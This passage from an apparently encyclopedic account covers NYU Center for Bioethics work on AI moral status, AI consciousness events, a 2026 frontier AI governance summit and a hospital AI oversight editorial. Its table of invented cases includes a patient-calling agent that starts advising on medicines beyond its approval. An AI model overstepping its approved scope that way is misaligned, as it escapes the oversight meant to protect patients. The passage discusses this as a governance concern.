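It is less clear whether Liao thinks an AI needs feelings to have rights. Massaguer Gómez reports that the 2020 chapter, like others in the same part of the book, holds that a machine with some degree of consciousness deserves some moral consideration. On its last page, Liao describes AI systems that want, suffer and reason, and uses the word "alive". Symons writes that Liao also considered when an AI might have a higher moral status than a human.

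The physical basis for moral agency may not require feelings. *Artificial Persons* (2026) cites an argument by the philosopher Semler that a system could have the core capacities for moral agency without any experiences. If Semler is right, an AI that feels nothing could be a rightholder on Liao's theory. *Artificial Persons* itself warns that people who look only for sentience will miss AI systems' higher capacities, which are the strongest reason for giving them moral status, and will give them a lower standing than they deserve.

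This creates a difficulty for Liao, who argues that human rights protect the conditions for pursuing a good life. It is hard to say what a good life would be for a system that experiences nothing. He could answer that achieving one's goals is good even if one feels nothing, and some philosophers hold that an AI could have well-being without consciousness.

*AI As a Moral Right-Holder* avoids the difficulty by adopting a rival theory, the interest theory of rights, on which a being can have rights only if things can go well or badly for it. On this theory, Betsy and a dog can have rights, but the broken lawnmower cannot. The chapter concludes that current AI systems have no well-being, and therefore no rights. The interest theory gives more believable answers than Liao's in these cases, but it does not explain why a human being should have a higher status than a dog, which Liao's theory was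 partly meant to do.

Liao returned to the subject on April 16, 2026, in a lecture at Penn State called "Artificial Intelligence and Moral Status". Penn State's announcement, *NYU bioethicist to present 'Artificial Intelligence and Moral Status' lecture*, describes the topic as whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration and what people might owe them. It does not include Liao's answers, so it does not show whether his view had changed.

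### NYU's program on nonhuman minds

Another group at NYU organized most of the events on AI consciousness that carried the Center's name. In September 2022, NYU Animal Studies' *Announcing the NYU Mind, Ethics, and Policy Program* (2022) introduced a program to study the minds and the moral, legal and political status of nonhumans, especially invertebrates and AI systems. The philosopher Jeff Sebo directed the program. Its faculty affiliates included Liao and Claudia Passos-Ferreira, another philosopher at the Center, as well as Block and Chalmers, who had organized the 2016 conference with Liao. The program later became a center, and the University of San Diego's *Institute for Law and Philosophy Speaker Series* lists Sebo as its director.

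The NYU Mind, Ethics, and Policy Program's (2024) list of events from fall 2022 to spring 2024 credits the Center as a co-sponsor of seven events. The Center was not the main host of any of them.

| Date | Event | Other NYU co-sponsors |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Chalmers on whether language models are sentient | Center for Mind, Brain, and Consciousness; Minds, Brains, and Machines Initiative |
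| December 2022 | Birch and Schneider on tests for consciousness | Center for Mind, Brain, and Consciousness; Animal Studies |
| Spring 2023 | Fischer on comparing welfare across species | Animal Studies |
| June 2023 | Workshop on animal and AI consciousness | none |
| Fall 2023 | Roundtable on the AI consciousness report | Center for Mind, Brain, and Consciousness |
| Fall 2023 | Godfrey-Smith on nervous systems and artificial minds | Center for Mind, Brain, and Consciousness |
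| April 2024 | The science of animal consciousness | Wild Animal Welfare Program; Center for Mind, Brain, and Consciousness; Animal Studies |

An eighth event, a podcast recording in January 2024 about the moral status of insects and AI systems, had no support from the Center.

Chalmers spoke on October 13, 2022, a few months after a Google engineer had claimed that one of the company's language models was sentient. He went through the strongest reasons for and against thinking that such models are conscious. In an essay the next year, he put the chance that the models of that time were conscious at under 10%. He thought they lacked several things that consciousness may require, such as unified goals and the feedback loops found in brains, but that later systems could well have them.

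### Testing for consciousness

In December 2022, Susan Schneider and Jonathan Birch compared ways of finding out whether a nonhuman is conscious. Schneider's test for AI checks whether a machine can understand ideas that would be strange to a being without experiences, such as surviving the death of one's body. The machine must not have learned from human talk about consciousness. Language models learn from enormous amounts of it, so they cannot take the test as she designed it.

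Birch's method is to look for markers of conscious feeling in animals, such as tending a wound or accepting some pain in exchange for a reward. In 2021 he led a review of the evidence on octopuses, crabs and lobsters, and the UK then included these animals in its Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022. The markers are better evidence about crabs than about chatbots, because chatbots are trained on human descriptions of pain and may be imitating them.

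The Center was the only co-sponsor of the June 2023 workshop, and NYU's *Workshop on Animal and AI Consciousness* (2023) lists the Mind, Ethics, and Policy Program as the organizer. The program chose early-career researchers through a competition. One of them, Rose Guingrich, studies how using chatbots and robots affects the way people treat each other, which could matter whether or not the machines are conscious. The featured speaker, the bioethicist Syd Johnson, wants bioethics to be less centered on humans.

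Three of the other winners later questioned whether moral status requires consciousness. According to *Artificial Persons*, Ali Ladak concluded in 2024 that AI systems with complex enough preferences and goals might have moral standing without being conscious. Adam Bradley and Brad Saad found it plausible that an AI incapable of consciousness might still matter morally.

That fall, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long, Yoshua Bengio and Grace Lindsay presented a report on AI consciousness that they had written with others. They took scientific theories of human consciousness and worked out what a computer would need to be conscious under each one. According to global workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialized processes at once. An AI system that shares information among its parts in this way therefore has one "indicator property".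 The more of these properties a system has, the stronger the case that it is conscious. Butlin and his colleagues found no strong candidates among the systems of 2023, but they saw no obvious technical barrier to building one.

The report's method assumes that the right computations are enough for consciousness, whatever physical system carries them out. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith disputed this in his talk the same season, arguing that nervous systems are special and that a conscious artificial mind would probably have to be more like a brain than many people suppose. If he is right, a program on ordinary computer hardware could have every indicator property in the report and still not be conscious.

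Liao's theory also covers anything that works in a similar way, whatever it is made of. Godfrey-Smith's argument is a problem for the theory only if moral agency requires consciousness. An AI could have the wrong hardware for experience and still be able to reason about right and wrong.

Long, Butlin and Bengio all worked on the report but have since focused on different concerns. Long founded Eleos AI, a small nonprofit that studies whether AI systems might have well-being or moral status. In 2024 he and Butlin, together with Sebo, Birch, Chalmers and others, urged AI companies to start preparing for that possibility. Bengio has been more worried that people will mistakenly attribute moral status to AI systems. In 2025 he warned that people who come to believe that AI systems are conscious may give them rights that make them harder to control.

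After the roundtable and Godfrey-Smith's talk, the Center's next event with the program was a meeting about animals on April 19, 2024. It accompanied the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness and covered reptiles, fish, octopuses and insects, among others. AI was not on the agenda. In August 2025, Winnie Street and Geoff Keeling, who study AI consciousness and moral status at Google, spoke at an event announced by NYU (2025). It is unclear whether the Center was involved.

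McGill's *Jeff Sebo Lecture* (2026) describes an April 2026 talk in which Sebo planned to argue that some AI systems may soon be conscious, "robustly agentic" or both. Sebo treats agency as a possible reason for moral concern in its own right, so his view is closer to Liao's than one that considers only sentience. But Sebo looks for agency in the system itself, while Liao thinks the physical basis for agency is enough.

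### Infants who cannot report what they feel

Passos-Ferreira works on a version of the same problem in human newborns. Scientists usually study consciousness by asking adults what they saw or felt and comparing the answers with brain activity. Newborns cannot answer, so researchers have to rely on behavior and brain scans, and decide how far findings from adults apply to a much less developed brain.

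The Center's page on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, lists several of her papers on the subject, including "Are Infants Conscious?" from 2023 and "Can we detect consciousness in newborn infants?" from 2024. In the second, she argued that the evidence from brain imaging and behavior together supports the view that newborns are conscious. No single finding proves it, because a brain might respond to a sound without the infant consciously hearing it. In 2026 she and Chalmers published a survey of views on infant consciousness.

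Her work connects to AI mainly through a forthcoming book about how to tell whether a human being, an animal or an AI is conscious. Her own chapter is about tests for infants.

On Liao's theory, a newborn would have rights even if Passos-Ferreira were wrong about newborn consciousness. Her conclusion still matters for how doctors should treat newborns, because an infant must be conscious to suffer during a medical procedure.

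## Governing frontier AI, and AI's share of the Center's work, 2023 to 2026

The Center's work on AI governance grew out of an agreement between NYU and several South Korean institutions. On September 22, 2023, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, came to NYU for the Digital Vision Forum, which marked a new agreement on AI research with KAIST, a South Korean science and technology university. According to NYU's announcement, reprinted in India Education Diary as *NYU and KAIST Announce Groundbreaking Partnership*, the partnership began exactly a year earlier at a first forum, where Yoon also spoke.

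Liao moderated the forum's panel on AI governance. The speakers included Luciano Floridi of Yale, Urs Gasser of the Technical University of Munich (TUM), Stefaan Verhulst of NYU and Shannon Vallor, who had co-written a chapter in Liao's 2020 book. According to TUM, they discussed the "what, why, how, when, and by whom" of global AI governance. LeCun also attended and stressed the need for guardrails, consistent with his 2016 view that sensible engineers would build them. NYU's announcement mentions no role for the Center beyond Liao's moderating.

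### The 2026 summit

The Center had a much larger part in a summit on frontier AI on February 6 and 7, 2026. Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems available at a given time. In December 2025, the Center and a KAIST research center on development and strategy set up three working groups, which held preliminary discussions before 60 experts met at NYU. KAIST (2026) lists participants from universities, civil society and seven technology companies, including Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. The Korea Foundation supported the event through a program for international research.

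The organizers wanted practical recommendations, so the participants voted as well as talked. The group on governance requirements discussed closer oversight and monitoring of high-risk AI. The group on institutional architecture considered how to design bodies that oversee AI. The group on implementation looked for measures that could work while there are no international rules, such as short-term governance tools and standards of corporate responsibility. Passos-Ferreira was one of the groups' five chairs, along with Verhulst and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer.

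The architecture group used three existing kinds of oversight as models. The US Food and Drug Administration decides whether a new drug can go on sale. Institutional review boards, the committees that review research on human subjects, must approve a study before it starts. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft and continues to oversee them in service. KAIST does not report which model the participants preferred. Aviation looks like the best fit for AI systems that change after release, because a drug remains the same substance after approval. Review boards have the advantage of working inside hospitals and universities, where they can judge how a particular institution plans to use a system. Basl and Sandler had proposed similar boards in 2016 to protect AI systems rather than people.

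The summit's achievements are hard to judge because neither KAIST nor NYU appears to have published the recommendations or the vote counts. According to KAIST's summary, participants agreed on the value of strong professional and oversight standards, shared responsibility and accountability. They also called the international human rights framework a critical foundation for governing frontier AI, which is close to Liao's approach to medical AI. Few people would object to these points, and the company employees and outside experts are more likely to have disagreed about who could order a company to withdraw a system, and on what evidence.

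Ryanna, a young researcher who attended with a KAIST lab, gives a more detailed account in *Reflections from the KAIST–NYU AI Governance Summit*. Ryanna reports that one keynote speaker objected to the word "frontier". He argued that the word is already a political choice because it implies a hierarchy and makes competition seem natural. He also warned that the benchmarks people use to define the frontier are unstable, so developers may be racing toward something they cannot define.

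The point about benchmarks matters more for regulators than the point about hierarchy. A rule that applies only to frontier AI needs a way to decide which systems count, and if the measure is poor, the rule will cover the wrong ones. The point about hierarchy is a fair warning about language, but it does not show that regulators should treat all systems alike. The most capable systems may deserve extra attention because people have had the least time to learn how they fail.

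Ryanna was most struck by a problem with classifying AI systems one at a time. Several systems that each count as low-risk can do serious harm together, and then nobody is accountable because nobody caused it alone. A participant compared this to early environmental law, which regulated individual sources of pollution but not the cumulative damage. By this account, neither the EU's AI Act nor South Korea's AI law deals with the problem.

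The summit ended with a public panel at NYU's law school, which Liao moderated before an audience of about 450. NYU School of Global Public Health's *Who Should Decide AI's Future* lists the speakers as the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, the law professor Kenji Yoshino, Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, Rorry Daniels of the Asia Society, Victoria Nash of the Oxford Internet Institute and Brad Carson, a former US congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation. According to NYU School of Global Public Health's *Governance is a Grind* (2026), Liao asked what governance frontier AI still lacks, what lessons other countries offer, and what people can do now given the political realities.

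Appiah warned of "constitutive deskilling", a loss of the abilities that make people who they are, such as discernment and creative thinking. He thought people who keep deferring to AI give up some moral autonomy each time and eventually lose the ability to think about what is valuable in their own lives. Daniels said that Western discussions tend to treat AI as a risk to manage, while much of Asia treats it as a "force multiplier" for solving immediate political and social problems. On this view, governments in Asia talk about human-centered AI partly for strategic reasons, because people will not adopt a technology they do not accept.

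### AI Ethics 2.0

Liao and the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby applied the summit's ideas to hospitals in *AI Ethics 2.0*, an editorial for the July 2026 issue of the *American Journal of Bioethics*. They argue that the first wave of AI ethics asked whether a particular model was fair, transparent and respectful of privacy. They think these questions still matter, but that frontier AI also needs institutions that keep monitoring it after approving it.

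They identify four features that distinguish frontier AI from older, narrower systems. Their examples of AI already in use include voice agents from the company Hippocratic AI, which phone patients to schedule screenings and tests and to handle follow-up. The last column of the table gives invented cases of what could go wrong with such an agent.

| Feature | Meaning | Possible failure of an agent that phones patients |
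|---|---|---|
| Dynamism | The system changes after deployment, and its risks change too | After an update, the agent gets worse at noticing a dangerous symptom |
| Autonomy | The system takes more steps with less oversight, and may go beyond its original purpose | An agent approved for booking tests starts advising patients about their medicines |
| Interaction | Systems that share data or trigger one another can cause harm that none would cause alone | The agent records that a patient feels well, and a scheduling agent cancels the check-up |
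| Context-dependence | Risk depends on the setting, the users, the system's independence and whether its decisions are reversible | An error that is harmless in a reminder about a routine test is dangerous in a call after surgery |

Liao and Blumenthal-Barby call such systems "categorically different", which is too strong. Liao's 2023 paper already dealt with dynamism and context-dependence in medical algorithms. Interaction, the newest of the four features, is the problem that worried Ryanna at the summit.

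The editorial also uses "frontier" more loosely than the summit's subject suggests. An agent that books appointments doesn't need to be one of the world's most capable systems. It is risky because it acts on its own with real patients, and a weaker model in the same job could be more dangerous. The speaker who distrusted the word "frontier" therefore had a good point where hospitals are concerned.

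### The four steps in a hospital

The editorial's first recommendation is that hospitals set up standing bodies with ethical, clinical and technical expertise and the power to approve, restrict, suspend or withdraw AI systems. Such a body might let the voice agent book screenings right away, but call patients after surgery only if a nurse checks its notes the same day.

The second is continuing review. The hospital would plan how to respond to failures before the first call, and clinicians could report problems without risking punishment. After each update, nurses could listen to a sample of calls and count the warning signs the agent missed.

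The third step is for professional associations, such as nursing boards and specialty societies, to require their members to be competent with AI. The nurse who reads the agent's notes would need to know what it tends to miss. The fourth step is for hospitals to sign purchasing contracts that, at a minimum, provide for transparency, audits and incident reporting, and settle how the company and the hospital share liability. If the agent misses a patient's chest pain, the hospital could then inspect the records and would already know who is responsible.

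These steps would catch many failures, but the third is weaker than it looks. Liao and Blumenthal-Barby cite a randomized study in which clinicians at every level of expertise were vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's advice too much. If medical expertise does not protect people from the bias, a course on AI's limitations may not either. Independently checking a sample of calls seems more reliable than asking a busy nurse to stay skeptical.

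The proposal also largely leaves out patients. None of the four steps requires a hospital to tell patients that they are talking to an AI, offer them a human caller or give them seats on the oversight body. This is surprising because Liao earlier defended patients' right to make informed decisions about AI tools. A hospital could easily add these protections to the first step.

The editorial also leaves out the "locked" algorithm, which does not change between releases and which Liao's 2023 paper offers as a partial solution to dynamism. If the maker of a voice agent used one, the hospital could review each version before it reached patients. Under the editorial's plan, the system may already have changed by the time anyone reviews it.

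A harder problem is that the steps mostly work one hospital at a time. According to the editorial, Hippocratic AI's agents have had more than 115 million clinical interactions with patients, across more than fifty health systems. A rare error might appear once or twice in each hospital and look like bad luck, although the combined records would show a pattern. Liao and Blumenthal-Barby ask who is responsible when harm builds up slowly over thousands of interactions, but a hospital committee is poorly placed to notice such harm. A national body that collected reports from every hospital, more like the aviation regulator, would be more likely to notice it.

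They have a practical reason for starting with hospitals anyway, since hospitals can act without waiting for a legislature. According to the editorial, the summit's working groups began from the premise that a lack of comprehensive regulation does not excuse a lack of governance.

### The evidence for urgency

The editorial supports its case with a series of figures, many of which are hard to check from its text. It cites a study in *NEJM AI* for the finding that 43% of surveyed health systems are piloting AI agents, while only 3% have moved them into live clinical work. It does not say who found that only 18% of health systems have an organization-wide AI governance strategy, or that the average time health systems take to buy AI has fallen from 8.0 to 6.6 months.

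The gap between 43% and 3% suggests that most hospitals still have time to set up oversight before agents do routine clinical work, which supports the argument. It also means that agents were less common in clinical care than some of the other numbers imply. According to the editorial, 61% of health-care technology executives are building or implementing agents or have a budget for them, but having a budget doesn't mean that a system is in use. The faster purchasing is only indirect evidence of carelessness, because buyers may have cut paperwork rather than ethical review.

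The editorial also cites an unnamed systematic review, which found that in 6% of cases clinicians abandoned a correct decision because a decision support system gave them flawed advice. This shows that the danger is real, but the figure measures only harm. To know whether such a system makes care worse overall, a hospital would also need to know how often the system corrected a clinician's mistake. Applying the finding to AI agents is a prediction, though a reasonable one if agents are more persuasive and do more of the work.

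The editorial does not seem to have drawn any published replies so far.

### What the Center teaches

AI has changed the Center's teaching less than it has changed its public events. As of June 2026, NYU's *Bioethics (MA)* described a 32-credit degree that required an introduction to bioethics, a no-credit introduction to public health, a practicum and either environmental ethics or public health ethics. None of the required courses is about AI. NYU still describes the degree as covering both medical and environmental ethics, as it did when the degree was founded, but students can now graduate without taking the environmental course. The requirements have therefore shifted more toward public health than toward AI.

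The practicum, a placement with an outside organization, shows the same priorities. NYU's examples include shadowing a palliative care doctor, studying a project to promote green roofs and helping advocates respond to confusion about vaccines. The degree's list of subfields includes new technologies, but the examples NYU School of Global Public Health gives are stem cells, cloning, assisted reproduction, genetic engineering and synthetic biology, not AI.

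Students who want to study AI have to find it among the electives, which make up 22 to 24 of the credits. The June catalogue lists 16 bioethics electives, and none has AI in its title. But NYU's *Global Public Health (GPH-GU)*, which describes the courses, mentions AI under three of them:

- "Technology, Public Policy and Health" gives AI the most space, including bias in health-care algorithms and the use of AI in diagnosis.
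- "Advanced Introduction to Ethics of Technology" covers the acceptable goals and design of AI systems, along with surveillance, misinformation and social media addiction.
- "Ethics, Technology, and the Future" is mainly about longtermism, the view that the long-term effects of actions mostly determine what people ought to do. AI is one of its applied topics, with climate change and nuclear war.

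An earlier version of the catalogue, online in February 2026, lists no AI courses, but several of its titles are blank. It was probably out of date, because NYU School of Global Public Health's *Courses* already listed all three of these electives that month. The difference between the February and June catalogues is therefore poor evidence that the Center added AI courses in the spring.

The June catalogue also lists three electives from outside the Center with AI in their titles: one on AI and society, one on AI in the criminal legal system, and "Data, AI, and the People's Health". The last was new in fall 2025. Rumi Chunara, a professor of biostatistics and computer science, designed and teaches it, according to NYU School of Global Public Health's *Cool Course* (2025). Judging by its prerequisites, few bioethics students could fit it in. It requires courses in regression and the programming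 language R, and the regression course requires one in biostatistics. Together with the elective itself, these courses come to 12 credits, about half of a student's electives.

The clearest sign of change is a three-credit spring course called "Advanced Introduction to Ethics of Artificial Intelligence". It has no prerequisites and is listed in NYU School of Global Public Health's *Descriptions & Syllabi* as of October 2026, without an instructor or start date. Its title follows the pattern of the Center's other introductory courses, so it is probably a Center course. It may also be new, because it was not in NYU's course catalogue as of August.

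The Center had taught the subject before under other titles. In spring 2024, NYU listed a graduate seminar on "technophilosophy" in the Center's program, which used philosophy to examine AI and virtual reality and used those technologies to clarify old philosophical problems. The Center's *Undergraduate Courses* describes "Ethics and Technology", a course that begins with AI, including autonomous weapons and self-driving cars, and also covers the moral status of robots. That course is closer in range to the 2016 conference than anything the master's degree requires.

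Other bioethics programs have also added AI. Columbia University's summer 2026 course *AI and Ethics* covered health, law and society, and in the fall the university offered another on AI in the clinic.

### Two annual workshops

The Center's Philosophical Bioethics Workshop invites research from across the field, so it gives another measure of the Center's ordinary work. In both 2025 and 2026, the ethics of AI was one of ten themes the Center said it welcomed. The programs turned out quite differently.

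| Topic | April 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Director on medical AI and informed consent; Lang on language models as moral advisers | none |
| Other digital technology | none | Joosten on digital consent |
| Medicine, reproduction and disability | Chappell on genetic choices in reproduction; Gligorov and Randall on deciding for patients who cannot | Dunkle on pregnancy; Aas and Howard on disability |
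| Research and animals | none | Eyal on research ethics; Fischer on laboratory animals |
| Memory | none | Aron on war crimes and altering memory |
| Other moral philosophy | Gibert on paternalism; Masny on "extension and replacement" | Shang on population ethics; Paul on transformation |
| Title not announced | Hare | none |

Two of the seven talks listed in the NYU Center for Bioethics' *5th Annual Philosophical Bioethics Workshop* (2025) were about AI. Sam Director asked whether "black box" AI, which gives no reasons for its answers, undermines informed consent, the question Liao had raised with the case of Jay's tumor. Ben Lang won the graduate student prize for a paper on language models that give people personalized moral advice. The phrase "dropping anchor or chasing a moving target" in his title suggests a problem for any adviser that learns a person's values, since those values can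 change.

The 2026 workshop, held three months after the summit, had eight talks, none of them on AI. Lukas Joosten won that year's student prize for a paper on digital consent. Joosten argued that network effects can be coercive. People may agree to a service's terms because everyone they know already uses it.

The drop from two talks to none does not prove that the Center has lost interest. The Center's *6th Annual NYU Philosophical Bioethics Workshop* says the organizers would choose five or six speakers by the quality of their abstracts, so the program depended heavily on the submissions. One or two good papers on AI would have changed the result. Still, the 112 people who attended, by the Center's count, heard mostly about subjects the Center has worked on for years. Josey Aron's talk on war crimes and memory, for example, was close in subject to Liao's 2012 remarks on soldiers and memory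 drugs.
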